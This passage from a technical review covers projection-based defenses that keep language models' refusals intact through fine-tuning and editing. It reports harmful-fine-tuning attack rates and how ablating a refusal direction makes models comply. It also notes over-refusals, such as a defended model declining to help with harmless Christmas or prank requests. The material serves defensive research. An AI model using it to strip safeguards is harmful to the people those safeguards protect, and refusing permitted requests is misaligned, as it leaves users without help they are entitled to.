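Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the method with its original code. They made 2,000 edits to each model in batches of 100, using CounterFact, a dataset that replaces true facts with false ones. On Llama-3-8B, the share of edits for which the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one rose from 7.8% to 99.3%, and it was 93.4% when the question was reworded. Both results are within one percentage point of those in the original paper. That paper also reported that AlphaEdit did better than unprojected editing with MEMIT, a batch version of ROME.

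It protected other facts less well. CounterFact includes questions about subjects closely related to the edited ones, whose answers shouldn't change. On these questions, Llama-3-8B's score fell from 89.5% to 69.0%, GPT-J's from 83.4% to 75.7%, and GPT-2 XL's from 78.1% to 66.1%. The corresponding scores on a second dataset, ZsRE, didn't fall. CounterFact's related questions are deliberately hard, so these drops don't mean that the models lost a similar share of everything they knew. But one would expect this kind of damage when the null-space guarantee covers a fixed sample and the test questions are close to the edits.

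Suresh and Hariharan then extended the sequence to 10,000 edits and tested the model after every thousand. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits, the most tested in the original paper, and degraded after around 5,000. Long editing sequences also weakened general abilities and refusal behavior. AlphaEdit's advantage was less consistent on newer model families. Suresh and Hariharan attribute this to architectural differences that the editing code wasn't written to handle.

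A protected subspace that never grows doesn't prevent eventual failure. As with other projection methods, AlphaEdit's null space is only approximate. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that AlphaEdit estimates it from a finite sample of keys, so edits can still change the knowledge it is meant to protect.

*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) used AlphaEdit to make 10,000 edits to LLaMA3, in 100 rounds of 100. It tracked the edited weight matrix's strongest singular directions, along which the matrix stretches its inputs most. These directions moved little in the early rounds, then rotated steadily. By the end, their similarity to the original directions was below 0.3, where 1 means no change. The model's scores on GLUE, a set of general language tests, collapsed in a similar pattern.

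A small example shows how this can happen even if every edit obeys the constraint. Suppose W has 3 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and all the sampled keys lie along the first coordinate. Edits can then change only how W treats the second coordinate. If they gradually raise the 0.1 to 5, the strongest direction of W switches from the first coordinate to the second. A sampled key of (1, 0) still gives (3, 0). But an ordinary input of (1, 0.1), with only 1% of its energy in the second coordinate, used to give (3, 0.01) and now gives (3, 0.5). This error grows with the accumulated update, even though the input is unchanged.

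If this is what goes wrong in real models, keeping updates small should help, and there is some evidence that it does. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the editing methods that keep working over long sequences all rescale the gradients behind each edit using running averages from earlier edits. Removing that step made performance collapse immediately. They prove that the rescaling, combined with a penalty on large updates, keeps updates bounded in size and makes them increasingly perpendicular to one another. They also found that early edits could make later ones more likely to succeed, whereas if a layer simply filled up, early edits would make later ones less likely to succeed.

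*BetaEdit* (2026) addresses the leakage directly and also applies a null-space constraint to the history of earlier edits. With this constraint, every editor it tested on GPT-J and LLaMA3 remained effective for 10,000 edits without corrupting the model. AlphaEdit's failure at around 5,000 edits therefore looks more like an accumulation of errors that better handling of earlier edits can slow. It is not a hard limit on what a model of fixed size can absorb.

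That bookkeeping adds computation. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) estimates that a direct implementation of AlphaEdit takes on the order of d³ + d²m operations per update, where d is the length of a key and m is the number of past edits plus those in the current batch. For Llama-3-8B, d is 14,336, so the first term alone is about 3 trillion.

With 100 facts in each batch, 3,000 edits are only 30 updates to the weights, so 3,000 safe edits don't show that 3,000 rounds of fine-tuning would be safe. Each update solves for a specific set of facts in a few layers, while a round of fine-tuning may take thousands of steps across every layer and can change the model's style and habits as well as its facts. The shape of the curve transfers better to fine-tuning. AlphaEdit looked stable over the whole range tested in its original paper, but problems appeared when the sequence of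 edits went beyond that range.

### Loss of plasticity

A network can lose plasticity, the ability to learn, even when nothing is done to protect its old knowledge. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues (2026) trained networks on very long sequences of tasks and scored them on the current task, so forgetting earlier ones didn't lower their scores. The longest sequence had 2,000 tasks, in each of which a convolutional network had to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Another had 800 shuffled-digit tasks, and a third had 20 steps in which the number of image classes grew from 5 to 100. Networks given standard training lost plasticity in all three sequences, and in a simulation of a walking robot whose floor kept changing.

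Their explanation involves the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In a simplified linear model of training, the part of the error that lies in a direction with curvature λ shrinks by a factor of (1 − ηλ) at each step, where η is the learning rate. After K steps,

remaining error = (1 − ηλ)^K × starting error.

With η = 0.01 and K = 1,000, an error in a direction with λ = 1 almost disappears, but with λ = 0.01 about 90% of it remains. A network whose Hessian has mostly near-zero eigenvalues therefore can't reduce most errors in the time available. Prakash and colleagues call this state spectral collapse. In one run on the photograph tasks, the Hessian still had a wide range of useful curvatures at the start of task 50, but only a few were left by task 300.

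The range of curvatures collapsed before the networks failed to learn. Methods that preserved plasticity, including some designed for different reasons, also preserved this range. Prakash and colleagues' remedy, L2-ER, penalizes large weights and rewards features that use many directions. It kept the networks learning in all four settings, while penalizing large weights alone worked in most settings but failed on the photographs. These results are good evidence that curvature and the ability to learn are correlated. Prakash and colleagues describe their causal claim as empirical, and the link was less clear on the 20-step sequence, where the tasks kept getting harder.

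They tested no language models or projection methods. They also fixed a fairly high learning rate in the digit experiment to make the loss of plasticity easier to see, because performance changed only slightly at smaller rates. Fine-tuning usually uses much smaller steps and far fewer rounds, so a language model may never lose plasticity this way.

Loss of plasticity would be hard to distinguish from a protected subspace that is too large, though, because in both cases the model learns each new dataset a little less well. A trainer could tell them apart by training three models on the next dataset: the current model with the constraint, the current model without it, and the original safety-trained model without it. If the current model learns less well with the constraint than without it, the constraint is limiting learning. If the current model without the constraint learns less well than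 the original model, earlier training has probably damaged its ability to learn.

The distinction matters because the usual remedies for lost plasticity could undo the protection. A penalty on large weights, like ordinary weight decay, changes the model's old outputs. Another remedy, continual backpropagation, resets neurons that contribute little to the current task, but refusals might depend on some of those neurons. To restore plasticity and keep the protection, trainers would have to confine the remedy to the free subspace, where there may not be much plasticity left to restore.

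## Projection methods built to protect safety

Since 2024, researchers have designed several projection methods specifically to preserve refusals. The papers that introduced GuardSpace, AsFT, Safe LoRA, SaLoRA and SafeGrad each tested a single round of fine-tuning, and none includes an over-refusal rate in its main results. Most of their tests mix harmful examples into the fine-tuning data, so they measure resistance to a customer who uploads harmful data more than to the damage that harmless data cause. The usual measure is a harmful score, the share of replies to harmful requests that a judge model flags as unsafe. It is close to an attack success rate.

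### How GuardSpace works

GuardSpace, from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, is the closest of the five to the input-side projection of GPM and Adam-NSCL. The trainer prepares each linear layer once, before fine-tuning:

1. Run harmful prompts through the safety-trained model and collect the layer's input vectors as the columns of X. Compute C = XXᵀ, which records how strongly the prompts use each input direction.
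2. Apply SVD to WC instead of W. This ranks the components of the weights by how much they matter for harmful prompts. Multiplying by C⁻¹ recovers W as a sum of the ranked components.
3. Use the 128 lowest-ranked components as the starting values of the LoRA matrices B and A, and freeze the rest.
4. Find the directions in which C has an eigenvalue of zero, meaning that no stored prompt uses them, and build the matrix P that keeps only those directions.
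5. Set the frozen weights to W′ = W − BAP, so that the layer initially gives the same outputs as before.

During fine-tuning, the layer uses the weights W′ + BAP, and only A and B change. For a stored input x, Px = 0, so the adapter adds nothing to the output, whatever the values of A and B. This remains true with Adam because P is part of the layer and still applies after every optimizer step.

Suppose a layer's weight matrix has 3 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and every harmful prompt gives it an input of the form (c, 0). NuSA-CL, which ranks directions by the weights alone, would count both directions as occupied. Harmful inputs have no component in the second direction, so GuardSpace freezes the 3 and lets training change the 4. If training raises the 4 to 6, the harmful input (1, 0) still gives (3, 0), while the output for a customer's input of (1, 1) changes from (3, 4)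 to (3, 6).

Taken literally, step 4 would often leave nothing to train, because the 520 prompts that Zhang and colleagues use probably supply enough input vectors to span a layer's entire input space. The fine-tuned models did learn their tasks, so the method probably treats small eigenvalues as zero and allows some change in those directions.

The stored inputs also come only from the prompts, not the refusals that follow, so even an exact projection would preserve only the probabilities of the first word of each reply. That could still be enough if, as some researchers think, safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer.

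### What GuardSpace's tests found

Zhang and colleagues mainly compare GuardSpace with AsFT (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which penalizes some updates instead of banning them. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat for one round on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest GSM8K math problems. The harmful score was 14.4% with AsFT and 3.6% with GuardSpace. Accuracy on the math problems was 26.0% with AsFT and 28.0% with GuardSpace.

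The table shows harmful scores, in percent, on the same test with different shares of harmful data. It includes Safe LoRA (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which edits an adapter after training.

| Harmful share of the data | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA | AsFT | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8 | 8.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 40.8 | 22.8 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 56.0 | 36.0 | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| 15% | 34.0 | 33.2 | 15.8 | 2.8 |
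| 20% | 60.0 | 40.8 | 20.8 | 2.4 |

AsFT's score rises with the share of harmful data and GuardSpace's doesn't, as one would expect given that AsFT penalizes unsafe updates and GuardSpace bans them. The gap disappears when the data is harmless. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 0.4%, which suggests a test of 250 prompts, so 2.4% and 2.8% differ by a single reply. The scores for ordinary LoRA (56.0%, then 34.0%, then 60.0%) also suggest that results vary a lot between runs.

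The two-point gain in accuracy may have little to do with safety. GuardSpace's adapters had rank 128 and AsFT's had rank 8, so GuardSpace had many more trainable parameters per layer. It is also unclear whether GuardSpace made the model safer than it was originally. The final paper reports a harmful score of 4.4% for the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, but an earlier version from 2025 reports 2.4%, and GuardSpace's 3.6% falls between the two.

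There is strong evidence that the safety benefit comes from the projection P. On the same data with 10% harmful examples, removing P raised the harmful score from 3.6% to 52.0%, close to ordinary LoRA's 56.0%. Keeping P but starting the adapter at zero gave 5.2%, so the starting directions matter much less. A random projector left the attack success rate near 100% on another set of harmful prompts, so the benefit depends on which directions P removes and can't come merely from restricting the adapter.

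Increasing the number of stored prompts from 120 to 220 lowered the harmful score from 24.8% to 4.4%, and adding more made little further difference. Math accuracy stayed between 26.8% and 28.2% throughout, so storing more prompts didn't noticeably limit the model's ability to learn the task.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test, again with one round and 10% harmful data, on four other models released in 2024. The average harmful score was 6.7% before fine-tuning, 53.5% after ordinary LoRA and 7.6% after GuardSpace. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score rose from 9.6% to 12.0% with GuardSpace and to 74.0% with LoRA.

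They also tried leaving a category of harm out of the calibration set. They built P from 520 hateful prompts about gender, nationality and religion, then tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 340 about disability. The harmful score was 0.59%, or two replies, the same as for the original model and far below LoRA's 34.4%. This is encouraging, but hateful prompts about different groups are probably more like one another than like requests for malware, so holding out malware requests would probably be a harder test.

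On new prompts, projection reduces the model's drift but doesn't stop it. For 180 harmful prompts, GuardSpace moved the model's internal vectors an average of 1.74 from their original positions, while LoRA moved them 9.71. Across three other sets of harmful requests, the average attack success rate rose from 3.4% in the original model to 5.6% with GuardSpace. On one of them, HEx-PHI, GuardSpace's harmful score was 18.8%, worse than both the original model (15.2%) and AsFT (12.7%). These losses are small for one round, but they could recur if someone keeps updating the model.

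Over-refusal is a bigger gap in the evidence. Zhang and colleagues print the model's answers to three borderline questions and judge them appropriate, but they don't report an over-refusal rate. Some of their other examples look like over-refusals. When asked how to be a grinch at Christmas, the GuardSpace model declined and recommended spreading positivity. It also refused to suggest pranks for Walmart. Zhang and colleagues present both replies as successes because the judge model classed them as harmless.

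GuardSpace's four fine-tuning tasks were sentiment classification, news classification, math, and dialogue summarization. None of them used general instruction data such as Alpaca, which weakened refusals most reliably in Cao and colleagues' experiments.

### Safe LoRA and AsFT: directions taken from the weights

Safe LoRA needs no safety prompts and acts only after fine-tuning has finished. For each layer, the trainer subtracts the weights of an unaligned model from those of the aligned one to get a matrix V. The unaligned model is usually the base model from which the developer built the chat model. The trainer then computes

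Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

and replaces the adapter's update ΔW with ĈΔW if

⟨ΔW, ĈΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖ĈΔW‖) < τ.

The left side is the cosine similarity between the update before and after projection. For an exact projection, it equals the fraction of the update's length that would remain. With a threshold τ of 0.35, Safe LoRA would project a layer's update only if less than 35% of its length would remain.

Safe LoRA projects the update on the output side, so the adapter can move a layer's output only in directions that alignment training also moved it. Along those directions, the output on a harmful prompt can change by any amount, positive or negative. Safe LoRA is therefore not a null-space constraint, which would require ΔWx = 0 for the inputs x that harmful prompts produce. Safe LoRA doesn't use any inputs.

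The extreme case is ΔW = −V, which turns the aligned weights back into the unaligned ones. Since ĈV = V, this update has a similarity of 1, and Safe LoRA would keep all of it. A rank-8 adapter couldn't reproduce −V exactly but could reproduce its strongest part.

The formula has another problem. If V is square and has an inverse, Ĉ simplifies to the identity matrix and removes nothing, and one would expect full training to produce a V with an inverse. The exact version did reduce harm in Hsu and colleagues' tests, so the matrix they computed can't have been the identity. Rounding errors in the inverse are one possible reason. They also offer a version that is about 250 times faster to compute,

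C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖,

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. This isn't a true projection, because it also rescales the update. Along a direction in which V has singular value σ, it multiplies the update by σ²/‖V‖. If alignment changed the weights only slightly, every such factor is small and the whole update shrinks.

Shrinking the update could explain Safe LoRA's most striking result. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat for one round on 100 harmful examples. Ordinary LoRA raised the attack success rate from 3.0% to 95.8%, and Safe LoRA brought it back to 3.0%. With Safe LoRA, the model scored 6.34 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, compared with 6.31 before fine-tuning. Deleting the adapter would have produced almost the same numbers, because it would have restored the original model.

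Hsu and colleagues tested Safe LoRA on a model fine-tuned on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, so 9% of the data was harmful. Projecting seven layers cut the attack success rate from 45.5% to 8.8%, while the summaries' word overlap with reference summaries stayed near 50%, well above the original model's 34%. After one round of fine-tuning on harmless Alpaca data, Safe LoRA cut the attack success rate from 86.7% to 6.7%. These rates probably overstate real compliance, because Hsu and colleagues counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. GPT-4 gave the Alpaca model's replies an average harm rating of only 2.25 on a scale from 1 to 5.

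Safe LoRA has done less well in other researchers' tests. When Zhang and colleagues tested it with 10% harmful data, it left the harmful score at 36.0%. *CSULoRA* (2026) proposes a version that keeps the part of the update inside the alignment subspace and gradually weakens the rest instead of removing it.

AsFT applies the same idea during training. It adds

λ‖(I − Ĉ)ΔW‖²

to the loss, which charges the model for the part of the update that Safe LoRA would remove. The update −V costs nothing under this penalty either. Yang and colleagues have some evidence that harmful fine-tuning doesn't usually take that route. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on harmful data and found an average cosine similarity of 0.0006 between the updates and V, compared with 0.0085 for random directions.

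But harmless updates might be just as close to perpendicular to V. If they are, the penalty mostly limits how far the weights move in any direction, and it would slow useful learning along with the damage. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe and colleagues, 2026) disputes that safety has separate directions, arguing that it is highly entangled with general learning.

In their own main test, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat for one round on 1,000 examples, repeating this with five shares of harmful data from 0% to 20%. The harmful score averaged 4.1% with AsFT, 6.8% with Safe LoRA and 21.5% with ordinary fine-tuning. Task accuracy was 83.8% with AsFT, 81.0% with Safe LoRA and 83.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, so AsFT didn't seem to slow learning on this task.

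### SaLoRA: fixing some outputs for every input

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, insert a fixed safety module into each adapter before training. They run about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses through the model and apply SVD to the layer's outputs. If the columns of U are the 32 strongest output directions, the layer then computes with

W′ + (I − UUᵀ)BA,

where W′ is the original weight matrix minus the adapter's starting value. The module I − UUᵀ stays fixed while B and A train.

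GuardSpace tries to keep a layer's whole output fixed for certain inputs, whereas SaLoRA stops the adapter from moving the output along certain directions for every input. SaLoRA's protection therefore extends to harmful prompts that were never stored, but it covers only 32 output directions. If the protected direction is (1, 0), the layer's output for a harmful prompt can still change from (3, 0) to (3, 5), and later layers may respond to the difference.

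Li and colleagues tested SaLoRA on the kind of harmless data that GuardSpace's tests left out. They fine-tuned four chat models on Alpaca for one round with no harmful examples. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the share of harmful replies rose from 0% to 23.7% with rank-16 LoRA, but only to 3.5% with SaLoRA. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it rose from 1.4% to 11.7% with LoRA and to 2.9% with SaLoRA. The test and calibration prompts both came from AdvBench, so SaLoRA may protect less well against unfamiliar requests.

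Oddly, fine-tuning Mistral-7B-Instruct with SaLoRA lowered its rate of harmful replies from 47.8% to 31.7%. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning weakened other features and so made the safety features relatively stronger. If that is right, the model may also have started refusing more harmless requests.

The module makes learning harder, and SaLoRA compensates by initializing B and A in directions relevant to the customer's data. Li and colleagues found that without this step, Llama-2-7B-Chat did worse on commonsense questions than with ordinary LoRA. With it, average accuracy was 62.9%, compared with 59.2% for LoRA, and the harmful rate was 0% instead of 7.8%. This experiment also used only one round of fine-tuning on harmless data.

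Zhang and colleagues had trouble reproducing SaLoRA's success. In their setup it did worse than every baseline they reported, so they left it out of their comparison. This may be because their standard test used 10% harmful data and SaLoRA works better with harmless data, or because SaLoRA is sensitive to the training settings.

### SafeGrad: removing conflicts at each step

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, edit the gradient throughout training. At each step, the trainer computes a gradient g on the customer's data and a gradient s on stored safety examples. As in A-GEM, the trainer edits g only if the two conflict, meaning that g · s is negative. SafeGrad then replaces g with

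g′ = g − (g · s / ‖s‖²) s.

Otherwise g′ = g. The model then takes a step using g′ + ρs, where ρ is usually 1.

For example, if g = (3, −1) and s = (0, 2), their dot product is −2. Removing the conflicting component of g gives g′ = (3, 0), and adding s gives (3, 2). The step therefore trains the model on the safety examples as well as avoiding damage to safety, which makes SafeGrad partly a replay method.

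The safety gradient comes from a loss that measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's, using 100 stored examples by default. SafeGrad recomputes it at every step, so it avoids the out-of-date gradients that are a problem for Orthogonal Gradient Descent. But each step protects only one direction, averaged over a batch of examples, so an update could weaken refusals for one kind of request without harming the average. Yi and colleagues also trained with AdamW, which can turn an edited gradient back toward the direction SafeGrad removed.

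SafeGrad still gave good results when Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B for one round on 1,000 sentiment-classification examples, of which 5% to 25% were harmful. The harmful score stayed between 3.3% and 4.4%, compared with 34.9% to 54.1% for ordinary fine-tuning, and average task accuracy fell only from 94.3% to 93.7%. With SafeGrad, the harmful score averaged 2.9% for Llama-3-8B and 5.8% for Qwen2.5-7B over the same range of harmful data.

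It is hard to tell how much of this comes from projection, because Yi and colleagues kept it in every version while varying the safety loss, the number of safety examples and ρ. The choice of loss clearly matters. With 20% harmful data, the harmful score was 4.4% with the probability-matching loss and 11.7% when they trained on the text of refusals instead. To isolate the effect of projection, they would need to run the same loss without it.

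The projection may rarely be needed when the data are harmless. On purely harmless data, the average cosine similarity between g and s was 0.02, so on average there was no conflict to remove. It fell to −0.05 with 25% harmful data and −0.16 when all the data were harmful. Any protection against harmless data would have to come mainly from the added safety gradient. SafeGrad's reported tests begin at 5% harmful data, so they don't show how well that gradient protects safety when all the data are harmless.

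SafeGrad also used more GPU memory than ordinary fine-tuning in the test with 20% harmful data (27.7 gigabyte-hours compared with 7.3), partly because it runs the original model alongside the new one.

### Protecting general skills during safety training

Some projection methods protect general abilities during safety training. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) projects the gradients of safety training so that a model keeps its general abilities while it learns to be safe. The paper reports strong safety without lower accuracy on math, code or instruction following, using 40% of a public safety dataset. OGPSA, another projection method, has the same aim. Both methods treat general skills as the old task and safety as the new one, so their success doesn't show that safety survives later training. Suppose a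 model refuses whenever the single output of one layer is negative. General prompts give that layer the input (1, 0), harmful prompts give it (1, 1), and both weights start at zero. Safety training under projection can change only the second weight, and it lowers that weight to −5, so the output for harmful prompts is −5. If a customer's fine-tuning later raises the first weight to 6, the output for harmful prompts becomes 1 and the model complies, even though the second weight is still −5.

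## Whether safety has fixed directions to protect

A trainer who computes a projector once, before fine-tuning, assumes two things. The first is that safety uses directions that other skills mostly don't need; otherwise, blocking updates along them would also block useful learning. The second is that those directions stay the same while the rest of the model changes.

Researchers use the word "direction" for several different things, and evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to another:

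- A refusal direction lies in a layer's activations. Moving the activations along it makes the model more or less likely to refuse.
- A Fisher direction is a direction of weight change. The top eigenvectors of the Fisher information matrix are the weight changes that alter the model's outputs most.
- An alignment direction comes from comparing the weights before and after alignment training, as in Safe LoRA.
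- An input direction is one that harmful prompts use as they enter a layer, as in GuardSpace.

### Evidence that safety uses few directions

Researchers find a refusal direction by averaging a layer's activations over harmful requests and subtracting the average over harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that adding this one vector to a chat model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, while removing the activations' component along the vector makes the model comply with harmful ones.

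Some models have several such directions. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) identified them at different stages of its own alignment training, then added each one to the finished models' activations on harmless requests. In Llama-3-8B and two Gemma 2 models, four to six directions per model each reduced compliance to below 80%, and two or three of those reduced it to below 10%. These are still very few directions in a space of thousands of dimensions.

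Refusal may also overlap little with other skills. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that safety and reasoning use the same neurons but different activation directions, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.13. A step along one direction has only 1.7% of its squared length along the other. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.012, so the overlap probably isn't accidental. The two directions are also somewhat opposed, so better reasoning pushes activations slightly away from refusal.

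Guo and colleagues estimated two Fisher matrices in weight space, one from 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and one from 100 science questions. They looked at the 64 largest eigenvalues in each block of weights. The largest made up 49% of the total for safety and 27% for science. In the second-to-last layer, the figures were 72% and 22%.

Some of the sharp decay in the spectrum comes from the measurement itself, because a matrix made from 100 gradients can't have more than 100 nonzero eigenvalues, however many weights the block has. The comparison with science questions is more informative, but some of the difference may arise because refusals resemble one another much more than answers to science questions do, and similar answers tend to give similar gradients.

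### The case against a separate safety subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether alignment directions are specific to safety. They took five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, subtracted each base model's weights from the aligned model's, and used SVD to rank the output directions of the difference. Then they fine-tuned the aligned models on either 20,000 math problems or 4,000 harmful examples, and kept only the part of each update along the top-ranked directions. If those directions were specific to safety, they should have carried much of the effect of the harmful data and little of the effect of the math data.

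The table shows the results of keeping a quarter of the directions, either the top-ranked quarter or a random one. Math accuracy is in percent, and harmfulness is a judge model's average rating from 1 to 5.

| Model | Math: before | Full update | Top quarter | Random quarter | Harm: before | Full update | Top quarter | Random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13 | 36 | 21 | 17 | 2.80 | 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.05 |
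| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47 | 61 | 53 | 50 | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61 | 72 | 64 | 63 | 1.47 | 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74 | 81 | 74 | 75 | 1.30 | 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| Llama-2 7B | 20 | 30 | 24 | 23 | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

The top directions held no more of the updates' energy than random ones, but in most cases they had more effect on behavior, for math as well as harm. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions are directions of general learning. The results for the two smallest models fit this conclusion well, because the top quarter of directions roughly doubled both effects compared with a random quarter. In the three larger models, the top directions increased the effect on harm more than the effect on math. This could reflect something specific to safety, but the gains in math are too small to be sure.

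Their second experiment mixed 20% harmful data into the math problems and tried to filter out the harm. Removing the top alignment directions reduced math accuracy faster than removing random directions did, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate. Keeping a random half of Llama-2 7B's update cut harmfulness from 3.08 to 2.15 and math accuracy from 30% to 25%. The model had scored 1.74 and 20% before fine-tuning, so the random filter removed about two thirds of the added harmfulness and half of the added accuracy. Keeping the top half of the alignment directions also gave scores of 2.15 and 25%.

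In a third experiment, they compared the main directions of different updates and found the strongest overlap between math fine-tuning and harmful fine-tuning. If safety had its own subspace, alignment training and harmful fine-tuning should overlap most, since the two change safety in opposite ways. The results held for a model aligned with a different training method. The projections didn't cause over-refusal in the two models they checked, which refused 3% to 6% of harmless prompts.

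These are good reasons to doubt the subspace that Safe LoRA and AsFT use, but weaker evidence about safety directions in general. The difference between a base model and a chat model includes everything the model learned about following instructions, so one would expect it to matter for math. To isolate safety, Ponkshe and colleagues also trained two base models on safe answers alone, but those models were still quite harmful (rated 3.41 and 3.54). Because these updates barely taught the models to refuse, they can't show much about which directions matter for refusal.

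Their fourth experiment found that harmful prompts and math prompts use overlapping activation subspaces. Two sets of activations can overlap almost completely by this measure and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose harmful prompts give the activations (10, 1) and (12, 1), and harmless ones give (10, −1) and (12, −1). The main direction of each set lies close to the first coordinate axis, so their overlap score is 0.97 out of 1. But the sign of the second coordinate separates the two sets perfectly. Real chat models seem to resemble this example, given how well Cao and colleagues' linear probes separated harmful from harmless requests.

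Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can find directions that control refusal in a particular model, but dispute that those directions form a stable subspace that a trainer can edit or protect without affecting anything else.

The choice of calibration set also changes which part of a model looks important for safety. Li, Su and colleagues (*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, 2026) ran published methods for locating safety-related weights on ten different sets of harmful prompts. For most models and settings, 28% to 72% of the weights or neurons identified with any of the ten sets were identified with all ten. This overlap is far above chance, and requiring agreement among all ten sets is strict. But the overlap fell sharply when they excluded parts that also mattered for ordinary instructions, from 62% to 16% for one method on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The parts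 that look specific to safety are therefore the least consistent across calibration sets.

### What a shared subspace costs

Even if safety occupies a low-rank subspace, useful skills can depend on that same subspace. The Fisher matrix for refusals shows which weight changes disturb refusals, but not which changes are needed to learn from a customer's data.

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both starting at 0, and safety depends only on a. Its Fisher matrix has rank 1. The customer's loss is

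½[9(a − 1)² + (b − 1)²],

which starts at 5. Ordinary fine-tuning brings it to 0. Projection can change only b, so the loss stops at 4.5. Blocking one direction out of two has blocked 90% of the improvement.

For a small step, the share of progress that projection removes is

‖Pg‖² / ‖g‖²,

where g is the new gradient and P projects onto the protected subspace. A trainer can measure this before fine-tuning begins. If the 1.7% overlap between reasoning and safety carried over to weight updates, projection would cost almost nothing, but the cost could be much higher for a customer whose data resemble safety prompts.

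Projection can protect safety even when safety is entangled with the customer's task, as long as the projector also blocks updates along the directions they share, though the model then learns the task less well. GuardSpace's results fit this view, since its projector protected refusals and a random one didn't. If the trainer protects only the directions that seem unique to safety, a later update can still change refusals through the shared ones.

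Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) found the same trade-off in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, where they penalized changes in the model's activations along the original refusal direction during fine-tuning. With a penalty weight of 0.1 or 0.2, the model stayed safer without losing task performance. With a weight of 1 or 2, it was safer still but gained less from the new data.

### How curvature can undo a safe start

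Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that fine-tuning can damage safety even if its first gradient avoids every sensitive direction. Let θ* be the aligned model's weights, g the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, F the Fisher matrix for a safety skill, and P the projector onto the top d eigenvectors of F. The argument requires three conditions at θ*:

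1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** The top d eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the rest add up to at most a small number ε.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The gradient has almost no component in the sensitive subspace, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The fine-tuning loss curves in a way that turns the gradient toward the sensitive subspace. Formally, ‖F^½ P∇g·g‖ ≥ γ, where ∇g is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss and γ is positive.

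In the continuous version of gradient descent, the weights move with velocity −g. The gradient changes as they move, which gives them an acceleration of ∇g·g. After a short time t,

θ(t) − θ* = −tg + (t²/2)∇g·g + O(t³),

with g and ∇g evaluated at θ*. Inside the sensitive subspace, the second condition makes the first term negligible, but the third condition keeps the next one. The weights therefore drift into the sensitive subspace by an amount that grows as t². Safety loss is roughly ½ΔᵀFΔ for a weight change Δ, so it depends on the square of the drift and grows as t⁴. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

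A model with two weights, s and u, shows how this works. Both start at 0, the safety loss is 16s², and the fine-tuning loss is

½(s² + su + u²) − u.

The first gradient is (0, −1), so the first step changes only u. But the gradient for s is s + u/2, which becomes positive as soon as u does, and training then pushes s below zero. For small t, s ≈ −t²/4, so the safety loss is on the order of t⁴.

The t² drift is better supported than the t⁴ loss. The proof shows that the weights enter the subspace that was sensitive at the start, but not that safety must decline at the stated rate. The formula ½ΔᵀFΔ leaves out terms of order t³, which can be larger than t⁴ for small t and can cancel the predicted damage. For example, if the safety loss is 16(s + u²/4)² instead of 16s², all three conditions still hold with the same F, but the weights move almost along the bottom of a curved valley and the safety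 loss grows only as t⁶/9.

### What changes when every step is projected

Springer and colleagues apply their second condition to null-space defenses such as GuardSpace. They call these defenses a "snapshot" solution and say that curvature will inevitably bend the weights back into sensitive regions unless the trainer keeps updating the projection.

The theorem doesn't prove this, because it describes an unprojected run whose first gradient merely happens to be orthogonal. A projection method removes the protected part of every update. If the raw update at step k is dₖ, the total movement in the protected subspace is

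P(θ − θ*) = −η Σₖ P(I − P)dₖ = 0,

since P(I − P) = P − P² = 0. Curvature can change dₖ, but the projector removes whatever part of it points into the protected subspace. The same holds for Adam if the trainer projects its output.

In the example with safety loss 16s², projection keeps s at 0 while u moves to 1. The safety loss stays at 0, and the fine-tuning loss falls from 0 to −1/2. Without projection, the fine-tuning loss would have fallen to −2/3, so projection reduces the improvement by a quarter, but the safety loss would have risen to about 7.1.

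When P is fixed and the trainer applies it at every step, any loss of safety must come from somewhere else:

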